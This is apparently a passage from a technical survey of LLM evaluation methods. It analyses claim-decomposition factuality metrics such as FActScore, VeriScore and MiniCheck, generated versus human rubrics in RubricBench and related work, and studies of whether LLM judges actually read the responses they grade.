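Nguyen and colleagues also use the questions to revise summaries. The system lists the unanswered questions and the conflicting answers, and an LLM rewrites the summary to fix them. For summaries that started out poor, coverage scores rose by up to 84% and consistency scores by up to 47%. A model given the questions it failed can raise its coverage score just by answering them, so human ratings would be better evidence of improvement. Revision also requires the metric to locate errors correctly, which Kamoi and colleagues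 found to be the older metrics' main weakness. If a question about "Castleford" repeats the wrong scorer from the summary, the feedback could lead the LLM to change the one name that was right.

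## Claims as the artifact: splitting an answer and checking the parts

Claim-based metrics check an answer's statements one at a time, without using questions. This can stop one error from affecting the other checks. For example, a question about Castleford that also names the wrong try scorer has no correct answer, but a model can check the claim that Leeds beat Castleford without knowing who scored. Whether the error affects other checks depends on how the generator splits the text.

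### From an answer to a score

Min and colleagues set the pattern with FActScore in 2023, and two other metrics, SAFE and VeriScore, adapted it in 2024. The three share most of their steps:

1. A model splits the answer into short claims. FActScore and SAFE try to cover every fact, while VeriScore extracts only claims that an outside source could confirm.
2. Each claim has to make sense alone, so "he" becomes a name. SAFE rewrites the claims in a separate step. VeriScore does this during extraction, when its model works sentence by sentence but can see the whole answer.
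3. A search finds evidence. FActScore searches Wikipedia, and the other two use Google.
4. A model labels each claim as supported or unsupported.
5. A rule combines the labels, usually into the share of claims that the evidence supports.

Steps 1 and 2 are the generator, and steps 4 and 5 are the scorer. Step 3 depends on both, because the search starts from the claim. If the claim is badly worded, the search can retrieve the wrong evidence, and even a perfect verifier may then give the wrong label.

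Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, estimate that VeriScore extracts 23 claims from an average answer of 14 sentences. Extracting and checking these claims requires 14 requests to the extraction model, 23 searches and 23 requests to the verifier, which together take about 100 seconds per answer.

### One sentence, three splits

A tweet from March 2015 reported that a Germanwings jet carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues use it as an example in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, a study of news rumours. The jet was carrying 150 people, 144 passengers and six crew, so only the tweet's number was wrong.

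| Split | Claims | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| good | A Germanwings jet crashed. The Germanwings jet that crashed was carrying 148 people. The Germanwings jet crashed in southern France. The Germanwings jet that crashed was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. | 3 of 4 |
| loses context | A jet crashed. The jet was carrying 148 people. The crash was in southern France. The flight was from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. | 4 of 4, if the search finds a different jet with 148 people |
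| padded | The four good claims, plus: Germanwings is an airline. The jet was carrying people. France is a country. Barcelona is a city. | 7 of 8 |

The loss of context could also lower the score, since a strict verifier might reject every claim that doesn't identify the jet. The padding raises the score whenever the verifier accepts obvious truths.

In the split that Akhter and colleagues print for this tweet, one claim refers to "the jet" without naming it. This does no harm in their study, because people had already linked each rumour to articles about the right event. Similarly, *MiniCheck* found that rewriting claims to stand alone left GPT-4's accuracy at 75.3% when the claims came with the documents to check them against. According to the paper, rewriting should still matter when a pipeline has to search for its evidence.

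A score of 3/4 describes the tweet well, but some pipelines need a single verdict. The tweet is false if every part must pass, but true by majority vote. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) takes the harmonic mean of the verifier's scores and accepts a claim if the mean is above 0.5. Three parts at 0.95 and a fourth at 0.30 give 0.62, which passes, but if the fourth is at 0.05 the result is 0.17, which fails. The dataset labels the tweet true because the crash matters more than the exact headcount, but none of these rules weights the parts by importance.

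The rule for combining the verdicts on a claim's parts can undo the benefit of splitting it. *CREDENCE* (2026) argues for splitting because evidence for two parts of a claim can obscure evidence against the third. But one passage describes its rule as a majority vote, while another says that a claim is rejected if any part is refuted. Under a majority vote, a claim with two supported parts and one refuted part would still be accepted.

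### Size, coverage and checkability

The size of the claims changes the score even when every verdict is right. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, a model graded the same biographies by claim and by sentence, with roughly five claims to a sentence. For biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the grader accepted 72% of the objective claims but only 46% of the sentences. If the false claims were spread randomly, only about 20% of the sentences would pass, so errors probably cluster in the same sentences.

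Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measure size as

$$\text{atomicity} = \log_2(\text{number of pieces of information})$$

A higher atomicity means a larger claim, despite the name. A single fact has an atomicity of 0, a pair of facts has 1, and the Germanwings sentence, which contains four facts, has 2. Fragments such as "String exists", from a sentence about a poetry collection called *The String*, have an atomicity of −1.

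FActScore's prompt is designed to produce single facts, but this isn't the best claim size for every verifier. Lu and colleagues measured a verifier's confidence as the gap between its probabilities for "true" and "false". For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with retrieved evidence, confidence peaked at two facts per claim. They then trained a small model to decide whether to split each claim further, rewarding it when the verifier's confidence rose. This raised accuracy by an average of 0.12 over existing splitting methods.

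A verifier's confidence can be measured without human labels, and in tests it had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy. Using it as a reward is still risky, because a verifier should also be very confident about trivial claims, such as that France is a country. The verifiers tested had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one may handle larger claims.

People and models also split text differently. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT split 48 of 277 sentences into more claims than human annotators did, and 18 into fewer. For the other 211 sentences, the claims were worded nearly the same, with a word overlap of 0.88.

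Some faults are visible only when the claims are read together. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* therefore grades single claims on verifiability, faithfulness and clarity, but grades all the claims from a sentence together on coverage and uniqueness. DecompScore, from *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, counts how many of the generated claims the original text supports. Leaving facts out lowers the count, but breaking facts into fragments raises it, so DecompScore can give a high score to the padded split above.

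Coverage also conflicts with checkability. VeriScore leaves out opinions, hypotheticals, advice and instructions because no source can confirm them. Hu and colleagues give an example using a short text about the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft. FActScore's method produced eight claims, including a vague one that "another factor" is the aircraft's ability to meet the military's needs. VeriScore's method produced five clear claims and left out the last sentence, about what the aircraft's success will depend on. Hu and colleagues count this as an omission, although the sentence is a prediction that would be hard to check. Excluding advice is more serious for medical answers, because the advice is often the part that could hurt someone.

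Claimify, a system that Microsoft researchers published in 2025, is more cautious with ambiguous sentences. If the context doesn't settle what a sentence means, Claimify extracts no claims from it. This avoids checking the wrong claim but leaves the sentence unchecked.

### Raising the score through the split

Padding can come from the generator, without any attempt to cheat. Splitting a false fact often creates true fragments, as when the wrong headcount also yields the claim that the jet was carrying people. Suppose a share $\theta$ of an answer's facts is true and the generator adds $m$ trivial truths for each fact. The score is then

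$$\frac{\theta + m}{1 + m}$$

If splitting an answer adds one trivially true claim for each fact, an answer that should score 0.80 scores 0.90, and one that should score 0.60 scores 0.80. This halves the gap between them and favors systems whose style produces more of these trivial claims.

A system can also try to raise its score by writing only what it is sure of. VeriScore counters this with a recall term. If an answer has $C$ checkable claims, of which the evidence supports $S$, and $K$ is the median number of claims across all the answers in the comparison, then

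$$P = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad R = \min\left(1, \frac{C}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and the score is zero if $S$ is zero. With $K = 20$, an answer with only five claims, all true, scores 0.40. An answer with 20 claims, 16 of them true, scores 0.89. But if the short answer adds 15 trivial truths, it scores a perfect 1.00. The recall term penalises short answers and, up to $K$ claims, rewards padding. It also makes each score depend on the other systems. If they write longer answers and $K$ rises to 40, the answer with 16 true claims out of 20 drops from 0.89 to 0.62 without any change to its text.

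Core, another method from 2024, filters padding out of the list of claims before scoring. It compares each claim with bland statements such as "this person exists", and keeps a set of claims that are more informative than those statements and don't repeat one another. This works against both deliberate and accidental padding, but the extra step can discard a claim that matters.

A false claim can also go unchecked because it is never extracted. Rajendhran and colleagues give an example in which an answer contained a letter in JSON with a quotation attributed to Admiral Chester Nimitz. VeriScore extracted no claims from it, while Rajendhran and colleagues' own metric extracted the quotation and marked it as unsupported.

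### Whether splitting helps

Splitting should help most when a mostly correct sentence hides a single error. In an example from *MiniCheck*, a summary states that some airlines consider weather and labour problems to be beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the transcript, the expert disagrees only about labour and agrees about weather. This error is much easier to see in the separate claim that experts disagree that weather is beyond the airlines' control than in the full sentence.

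On average, however, *MiniCheck* found almost no benefit from splitting in a test of about 13,000 claims from ten datasets. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% and its cost from $107 to $212. Of seven specialised checkers, four improved by 0.1 to 1.2 points and three got worse by 1.4 to 3.3 points. A claim passed only if every part did, which makes wrong rejections more likely, so a more lenient rule might have favoured splitting. The test also supplied the documents to check each claim against, and *MiniCheck* notes that splitting may still be necessary to find evidence.

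Hu and colleagues tested several ways of splitting text into claims, using verifiers of different strength. WiCE contains statements from Wikipedia, and FELM contains longer answers by ChatGPT. AlignScore is a small entailment model, and the MiniCheck verifier is a later version of MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters. The figures are balanced accuracies.

| Verifier and dataset | No split | VeriScore's split | FActScore's split |
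|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, WiCE | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| MiniCheck, WiCE | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| MiniCheck, FELM | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, FELM | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

They conclude that splitting tends to help weak verifiers and harm strong ones. The WiCE results mostly fit this conclusion, but on FELM the stronger verifier gained two points with one split and lost more than seven with the other. The choice of split mattered at least as much there as the strength of the verifier. Splitting also raised MiniCheck's F1 on FELM from 48% to about 68%, while the changes in balanced accuracy were small. The F1 gain most likely came from the pipeline accepting more answers.

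The pattern is clearer for text length. Hu and colleagues combined sentences from Bing Chat's answers into 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of claims. The table shows the F1 of the final verdicts.

| Length of text | 1 claim (no split) | 3 claims | 6 claims | 9 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sentence | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 3 sentences | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
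| 5 sentences | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 9 sentences | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Splitting longer texts into claims helped up to a point, but splitting a single sentence only made results worse. The best number of claims never exceeded the number of sentences, so these pipelines would have done better with much coarser claims than FActScore's.

Another of their length tests is less convincing. They lengthened the WiCE statements by adding the preceding sentences from the same Wikipedia section, and splitting then helped by up to one point. But they kept the original labels, even though an added sentence might be unsupported. Accuracy without splitting fell from 80.0% to 55.5%, and wrong labels could explain part of that drop.

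Hu and colleagues explain the results by multiplying the verifier's accuracy on the smaller claims by the chance that neither the split nor the search introduces an error. This product counts every such error as a wrong verdict, so it overstates their effect on accuracy. Hu and colleagues did not measure the two error rates separately.

Their catalogue of errors is more useful. They looked at cases in which splitting had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and found four kinds of fault:

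- missing context, such as a lost detail or the "because" between two facts
- ambiguity, such as "the research" or a surname alone
- over-splitting into redundant or trivial claims
- changed meaning, including invented information

FActScore's method mostly split answers too finely, and VeriScore's tended to lose context. When GPT-4o looked for these faults and the splitting model used its comments to revise the claims, accuracy on FELM rose from 57.9% to 67.0% for FActScore's split and from 67.3% to 68.3% for VeriScore's. The verifier stayed the same, so FActScore's nine-point gain came from better claims. Its pipeline had been less accurate than direct scoring, and the revision made it slightly more accurate.

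Newer models may benefit less from splitting. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims into yes/no questions lowered accuracy, mainly because some questions concerned side issues and distracted the model from the main one. Splitting was also redundant, because having the model reason through a claim several times and selecting the best attempt already covered the claim's different aspects. GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini are also far behind the models of late 2026, so splitting short claims probably helps less now than these tests suggest. Long answers still benefit from some splitting, if only to provide specific claims to search for.

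### What a faithful split can still get wrong

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* reports a manual check that found 99.8% of the claims faithful to the original answer and only three claims missing. This result and the catalogue of errors can both be right, because checking faithfulness only rules out claims that change the answer's meaning. "France is a country" is faithful to any text that takes it for granted, so a list padded with such claims can still score 100%.

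The remaining faults also add up over an answer. Only 13 claims (3.2%) did not make sense alone, but that averages almost one for each of the 15 answers. If every claim has to pass, one such claim can make the whole answer fail. Only three claims were missing, but their effect on the score depends on whether they were true, which the check didn't measure.

The same paper has some evidence for small claims. GPT-4o regraded a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts, and the two models agreed more often on claims than on sentences. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.78 to 0.84 for claims and 0.63 to 0.70 for sentences. Small claims therefore make the verdicts more consistent, even where they don't make the final score more accurate.

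### Gold labels, matched evidence and abstention

Akhter and colleagues kept the split fixed and varied the later steps. GPT-3.5 split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims with FActScore's method, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Three doctoral students labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified, using news articles from within two days of the event, and highlighted the sentences that justified the label. Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, then judged whether each resolved rumour as a whole was true or false.

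In the table, "gold" labels are the students' own. With "matched" evidence, each sub-claim comes with only its highlighted sentences. With "repeated" evidence, the prompt repeats all the evidence about the rumour after each sub-claim.

| Sub-claim labels | Evidence | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| *no splitting* | all | 0.564 |
| none | repeated | 0.581 |
| none | matched | 0.549 |
| gold | repeated | 0.587 |
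| gold | matched | 0.627 |
| predicted by Qwen3-14B | repeated | 0.434 |
| predicted by Qwen3-14B | matched | 0.596 |
| predicted by a graph network | repeated | 0.442 |
| predicted by a graph network | matched | 0.584 |

Splitting clearly improved on no splitting only when the sub-claims had both gold labels and matched evidence. With repeated evidence, the gain from gold labels could be chance. Compared with repeated evidence, matched evidence lowered the score by 0.032 without labels and raised it by 0.040 with gold labels. Going from repeated evidence without labels to matched evidence with gold labels raised the score by 0.046, and a Shapley split attributes about 0.042 of that gain to the labels and 0.004 to the evidence. The four results with gold labels or no labels therefore suggest that labels matter at least as much as matching the evidence to each sub-claim, which Akhter and colleagues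 conclude is the main bottleneck.

The gold labels are an oracle that already contains the verdict on each part, so they test only how well Qwen combines correct verdicts. The highlighted sentences also partly reflect hindsight, since the students chose them to justify their labels. Because the split never changed, 0.627 is not an upper limit for splitting itself.

The score is also low for a judge that has the right verdict on every part. One reason is that the label for a rumour doesn't follow mechanically from its parts, as the Germanwings tweet shows. Another may be that the prompts told the model to treat the sub-claim labels as hypotheses. The prompt without splitting also had different instructions, including a warning not to require perfection, so wording could explain some of the differences in the table.

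A pipeline would use predicted labels in practice. They seem to do well with matched evidence, scoring 0.596, but people selected that evidence. With repeated evidence, which needs no human help, the score fell to 0.434 and balanced accuracy was 0.44, below the 0.50 expected from a coin flip. The predicted-label results also seem to come from a test set of only about 55 resolved rumours, compared with about 274 for the gold labels, so small differences between the two sets of results mean little.

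Two other datasets had no labels or matched evidence for sub-claims, so splitting a claim could only repeat the same evidence for each part. With splitting, macro-F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, and from 0.737 to 0.725 on COVID-Fact, where the drop could be due to chance.

The graph network is a small model that Akhter and colleagues trained on the links between tweets and news articles. It was much worse than Qwen at labelling sub-claims, with a macro-F1 of 0.458 compared with 0.569, yet the final verdicts were almost as good with its labels. The reason seems to be how often it abstained. Out of 100 sub-claims that were really true or false, the two models did the following:

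| Model | Right label | Wrong label | "Unverified" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 55 | 30 | 14 |
| graph network | 42 | 25 | 33 |

An "unverified" label lets the final judge decide from the evidence, while a wrong label pushes it towards the wrong verdict. Qwen wrongly labelled about 18% of all sub-claims false, compared with about 5% for the graph network.

Abstaining leaves many false sub-claims undetected. The graph network recognised only 4% of them and Qwen 31%, so a newsroom looking for false rumours could not rely on it. Its results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.12, so "almost as good" is a rough description. The benefit also requires a final judge that can consult the evidence. FActScore has no such judge because it only counts supported claims.

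### Splitting and checking in one pass

Rajendhran and colleagues save time by extracting and checking claims in one step. Their metric, VeriFastScore, first searches Google for each sentence of the answer. A fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters then reads the answer with about 4,000 tokens of search results and writes out the claims with their labels. The average time per answer fell from about 104 seconds to 23, although the paper gives the overall speed-up as 6.6 times.

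The Llama model's scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80 for single answers and 0.94 for the average scores of 12 language models. GPT-4o, with three examples in its prompt, reached only 0.33 on single answers and found no claims in 29% of them. However, the Llama model was trained on VeriScore's outputs, so these correlations measure how well it copies VeriScore, not how well it finds errors. It reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same label, gave 18% a different label and missed 15%.

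Some of VeriFastScore's disagreements with VeriScore are improvements. One answer explained that unpredictable weather in a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms. VeriScore extracted the claim that *navigating* a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms, and marked it as unsupported. VeriFastScore kept the claim's original meaning and marked it as supported. A manual check of 401 claims extracted by VeriFastScore found none that it had invented, but it had missed claims in 29% of the 21 answers.

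VeriFastScore, the merged metric, still lists every claim with a verdict, so a reader can dispute a single item. But the reader can't see which of roughly 186 search snippets led to the verdict, and the model gives no reasons. Researchers also can't measure the artifact gap, because there is no separate verifier that could check an expert's list of claims.

Merging also lets the evidence influence the split. VeriScore's generator doesn't receive the search results, so weak evidence can't cause it to skip a claim. VeriFastScore receives the answer and the search results together, and if it tended to leave out claims it couldn't confirm, its scores would be too high. Comparing the missed claims with the extracted ones would show whether this happens.

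*MiniCheck* checks whole sentences instead of listing their claims. Its best model, with 770 million parameters, learned from synthetic examples to check all the facts in a sentence at once. It reached 74.7% balanced accuracy, close to GPT-4's 75.3%, at less than 1/400 of the cost. Its verdict doesn't show which part of a sentence is wrong, so the paper suggests splitting the sentence when someone needs to locate the error. A pipeline could check whole sentences first and split only those that fail, which would save most of the cost of splitting when most sentences are correct.

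## Checklists as the artifact: generated rubrics and expected facts

A model writes checklists without seeing the answer, so they can be used to detect omissions that a list of the answer's claims would miss, such as a missing warning or an ignored half of the request. Rubrics come from the user's request, and nuggets, the short facts that a good answer should contain, come from documents on the subject.

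The main experiments on rubrics and nuggets (expected facts) seem to give conflicting results on how well model-generated checklists compare with human ones. On a benchmark of hard comparisons, replacing a judge's own rubric with a human one raised accuracy by more than 20 points. In a contest between question-answering systems, model-generated nuggets produced almost the same ranking as human-edited ones.

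### One judge, three rubrics

Zhang and colleagues published RubricBench in March 2026 to measure how far generated rubrics fall short of human ones. They kept 1,147 pairs of responses from datasets in which people had already marked the better response in each pair. A pair qualified if the request had several requirements, stated or unstated, or if judge models made at least two reasoning errors when comparing the responses. It also qualified if the worse response looked better on the surface, for example because it was at least 1.5 times as long. Two annotators then wrote yes/no criteria for each request without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, usually into four to six items.

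Each judge compared the pairs without a rubric, with a rubric it wrote, and with the human rubric. For six of the seven judges, the table shows how often each chose the response that people preferred.

| Judge | Own rubric | Human rubric | Artifact gap | No rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 | 38.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 | 56.9% |
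| GPT-5.1 | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 | 40.2% |

Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than a coin flip, probably because the selection favoured pairs with misleading surface features. Reversing all of DeepSeek's direct verdicts would give 61.2% accuracy, more than it achieved with its own rubrics. Its 19-point gain from writing a rubric may therefore come largely from relying less on length and formatting. The other judges gained between 1.6 and 6.5 points.

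Even these small gains depend on the set-up. When *Support Vector Rubrics* repeated the test, GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1% without a rubric and 51.8% with its own. Across five judges, the average was 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with one. Human rubrics gave much more stable results. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, they gave 83.1%, compared with 84.7% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Newer models now outperform the judges in both papers, so the gap between generated and human rubrics may be smaller today.

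Extra computation did not close the gap. Raising the number of sampled rubrics from 4 to 32 lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8% and left Gemini 3 Flash's at about 57%. Asking the models to revise their rubrics also made little difference. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria per request, and 85.3% with up to eight.

### What the generated rubrics miss

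One user asked for Java code to convert SQL queries into MongoDB queries and handle "all the cases", which no short program can do. Response A was a partial converter that claimed to handle everything. Response B explained that full conversion wasn't feasible and offered to support a limited set of queries. People preferred Response B.

The human rubric required the response to admit that covering all cases is unrealistic, state which queries the code supports, and implement those. The generated rubric instead required a particular software library and design pattern, neither of which the user had mentioned, and treated "all the cases" as mandatory. With this rubric, the judge rejected B as incomplete and accepted A.

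A similar failure occurred when a user asked for the savings on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, but the generated rubric rewarded correct arithmetic, so the judge preferred a response that assumed 3%. In both cases the generator took the request as given despite its false or missing premise, much as a question about Kevin Sinfield's try presupposes that he scored one. A generator can therefore inherit a mistake from the task even when it isn't shown the output.

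The effect was worst on safety requests. Judges using rubrics from Gemini 3 Flash were right only 25 to 29% of the time, compared with about 90% with human rubrics and 50% for random guessing. The generated criteria tended to reward doing what the user asked, so a judge that applied them faithfully marked down proper refusals.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria with human ones, counting a generated criterion as a match only if it would accept and reject essentially the same responses as a human criterion. The table gives the results for five methods of writing rubrics.

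| Method | Criteria per request | Human criteria found | Generated criteria without a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |

The low recall is a problem because even the best method missed nearly half of what people considered essential. CheckEval probably did best because it starts from broad criteria that people chose.

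The last column, which Zhang and colleagues call a "hallucination rate", is much weaker evidence, because a criterion absent from the human list isn't necessarily wrong. It may be sensible but optional, or it may divide a human criterion differently. A model's list can also have more unmatched criteria simply because it is longer. If people wrote five criteria and a model wrote fifteen, including exact copies of all five, ten of the fifteen (67%) could have no match.

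A separate rating by Claude Haiku 4.5 supports this doubt. The model rated how necessary each criterion was to the request, on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented requirements, to 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. By these ratings, most unmatched criteria were therefore not inventions. The bigger problem seems to be that the generators included many reasonable requirements but missed the one that decided the comparison.

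### Errors with a good rubric

Accuracy levelled off near 85% with human rubrics, partly because judges often identified a failed requirement but didn't treat it as binding. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that response B lacked this, but chose B for its better explanation. In another, a user wanted a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback, but the judge chose one with a fictional quarterback because it met four of the five criteria.

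A rubric can also cause errors, even when a person wrote it. On one request for health advice, both responses met every criterion, so the judge broke the tie with a criterion of its own. The 15% shortfall is therefore not entirely due to the scorer.

Some labels are debatable too. The SQL request also appears among the errors with human rubrics, but this time Zhang and colleagues fault the judge for choosing B, whose code compiles but has only comments where the conversion should be. This conflicts with the earlier description of B's code as functional, if the two responses are the same as before.

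*Support Vector Rubrics* examined the 42 pairs that its judge got wrong with both human and learned rubrics. It attributed 18 to matters of taste, 5 to probable labelling mistakes and 19 to criteria that the judge couldn't apply reliably, such as whether a response started with a verb.

### Is the rubric the bottleneck?

Zhang and colleagues' best evidence comes from a small experiment with an ideal scorer. Two experienced annotators and a Gemini judge each applied both human-written and Gemini-written rubrics to 100 randomly chosen pairs.

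| | Gemini's rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini as judge | 54% | 83% |
| People as judges | 61% | 92% |

Better rubrics raised accuracy by about 30 points whoever applied them, while replacing the judge with people added 7 to 9 points. A Shapley split attributes 30 points of the 38-point total gain to the rubric and 8 to the judge. With 100 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of 5 to 10 points, which is too small to explain the gap between the two effects. The experiment did not test people judging without a rubric. If they would have scored well above 61%, Gemini's rubrics lowered their accuracy.

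So on these pairs, the rubric was the main bottleneck. The finding may not extend to ordinary comparisons, because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs on which direct judgment tends to fail. The human rubrics also had advantages besides human authorship. Each one combined the work of three people, and the team spot-checked some against other model responses to make sure the criteria could separate good responses from bad ones.

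Results are very different on three less selective benchmarks, RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. *Support Vector Rubrics* reports that GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% on them when scoring directly, without a rubric, 78.5% with its own rubrics, and 87.2% with the paper's learned rubrics. This fits the break-even rule, since the better direct scoring is, the better artifacts have to be to improve on it. These benchmarks have no human rubrics, so the size of the artifact gap there is unknown.

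### Learning which criterion decides

*Support Vector Rubrics* starts from the idea that generated rubrics describe good answers in general, when a judge needs criteria that separate two close answers. Its method, published in June 2026, doesn't write a new rubric for each request. It builds a bank of about 1,000 criteria from some 36,600 comparisons in HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, in several steps:

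1. A model reads a request with its preferred and rejected responses, and proposes criteria that the preferred one meets better.
2. A small network learns which criteria suit which requests, and how much weight each deserves.
3. The method finds comparisons that the current weights get wrong or barely right. For each, a model writes a plausible but worse response as an extra test.
4. The model proposes new criteria for these hard cases, and the method drops redundant or unused ones. The cycle runs three times.

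For a new request $x$ with responses $r_a$ and $r_b$, the network selects six criteria from the request alone. The judge's verdicts then combine into a margin:

$$F(x, r_a, r_b) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i$$

Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is the relevance of criterion $i$ to the request, $w_i$ is its general importance, and $z_i$ is the judge's comparison of the two responses on that criterion. $z_i$ starts at 1 if only $r_a$ passes, −1 if only $r_b$ passes, and 0 otherwise. The judge also picks the response that does better on the criterion, which adds 0.25 if it picks $r_a$ and subtracts 0.25 if it picks $r_b$. A positive margin means $r_a$ wins.

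For the SQL request, the weights can change which response wins. Suppose the rubric has three criteria: honesty about limits, use of a suitable library, and tidy code. Response B passes only the first and response A only the other two, so the three values of $z_i$ are −1.25, 1.25 and 1.25. With equal weights of 1, the margin is 1.25 and A wins. If the verdicts stay the same but honesty has a combined weight of 3 and the others 0.5 each, the margin is −2.5 and B wins.

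The experimental results are consistent with this example. On RubricBench, setting the weights of the six selected criteria to 1 lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 82.8% to 64.3%, while keeping only the top criterion for each request still gave 81.5%. Accuracy was 73.5% when the model was given the usual instruction to describe a good response instead of contrasting two responses. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the criteria for the bank, so it could already express useful criteria, but it had to learn from human choices which of them would matter.

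Those choices give the method information that isn't in the request, so it can outperform a model that writes rubrics from the request alone. They also make the result harder to interpret, because HelpSteer3 is one of the datasets that RubricBench drew its pairs from. The researchers removed training examples that shared long strings of words with the test sets, but the method may still have learned the tastes of the same group of raters. Separate results for pairs from the other datasets would help show whether it did.

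On code, which makes up 24% of RubricBench, accuracy rose from 59.0% with the judge's own rubrics to 83.4% with criteria from the bank. Yet the bank's code criteria accounted for only 32 of about 45,700 selections, so general criteria must have produced most of the gain. Some of these reward sticking to what the user requested, which may favor shorter responses. On pairs chosen partly because the worse response was longer, a judge that prefers short answers could score well without understanding the code. A rule that always picks the shorter response would be a useful baseline.

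The learned rubrics were still weaker on safety, at 83.8% compared with 92.5% for human rubrics, and the bank had only 33 safety criteria. It also lacked a criterion for whether the response did the task at all. When a user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction, the judge preferred a neat list of suggestions to the rewritten text.

### Borrowing rubrics from similar questions

A cheaper approach is to show the generator human rubrics for similar requests. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) tested this on 300 health questions from HealthBench. The generator, Qwen3-14B, wrote rubrics with no examples, with 20 random examples, or with the 20 examples whose questions were most similar. A small judge model then scored physician-written responses with each generated rubric and with the physicians' own rubrics.

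The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43 without examples, 0.47 with random ones and 0.55 with similar ones. Similar examples also reduced the share of physicians' criteria that the generator missed from 56% to 41%, at a lenient similarity threshold. These figures measure agreement with another rubric, not with physicians' verdicts on the responses. Because the same judge applied both rubrics, some of its errors probably affect both sets of scores and raise the correlation.

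Qwen gave some criteria the wrong sign, a simpler fault that shows in the average scores. They were 0.37 with the physicians' rubrics but −0.04 with the rubrics that Qwen wrote without examples. In HealthBench, a criterion with negative points describes bad behaviour, so meeting it lowers the score. Dhole prints one of Qwen's rubrics, for a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit, and five of its ten criteria have the wrong sign. For instance, a response loses two points if it "avoids making definitive diagnoses without clinical assessment", even though this is good behaviour.

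The positive items in that rubric total 17 points and the negative items total −17. A response that does everything right therefore scores zero, while one that gives the recommended advice but also makes all five mistakes gets full marks. Even random examples raised the average score to 0.40, so much of the examples' benefit may have come from showing Qwen how the points work. A program could catch many such errors before scoring by flagging negative criteria that begin with "avoids" or "does not".

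Similar examples also made the rubrics more repetitive. The version for the same woman has two criteria that reward recommending a transfer to a better-equipped hospital and a third that penalises failing to recommend it, so a single omission can lower a response's score three times.

### Predicting the verdict without the answer

Even a good criterion is useful only if the judge compares it with the response. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (September 2026) raised doubts about whether judges do this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judge responses by four other models against HealthBench's physician-written criteria. They then trained classifiers to predict its verdicts from the text of each criterion, without the conversation or the response. The classifiers had a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88, compared with 0.50 for a classifier that ignores the text.

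The judge may still have taken the responses into account. The wording of a hard criterion can often show that most responses will fail it. HealthBench also has many criteria for rare mistakes, such as advising someone to treat a fever with herbal steam. Most responses don't give that advice, so a careful judge would almost always answer "not met". The words "fail" and "not" were indeed more common in criteria with that verdict.

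The difficulty of the criteria could explain the result, so Bagaria and colleagues also changed the responses. For 493 criteria, another model wrote one response that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge got both right in only 37.7% of cases, got both wrong in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. The figures imply that the judge passed about 59% of the responses that met the criterion and failed about 60% of those that violated it, which gives a Youden's index of only 0.20. Some responses may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, although the researchers checked them by hand.

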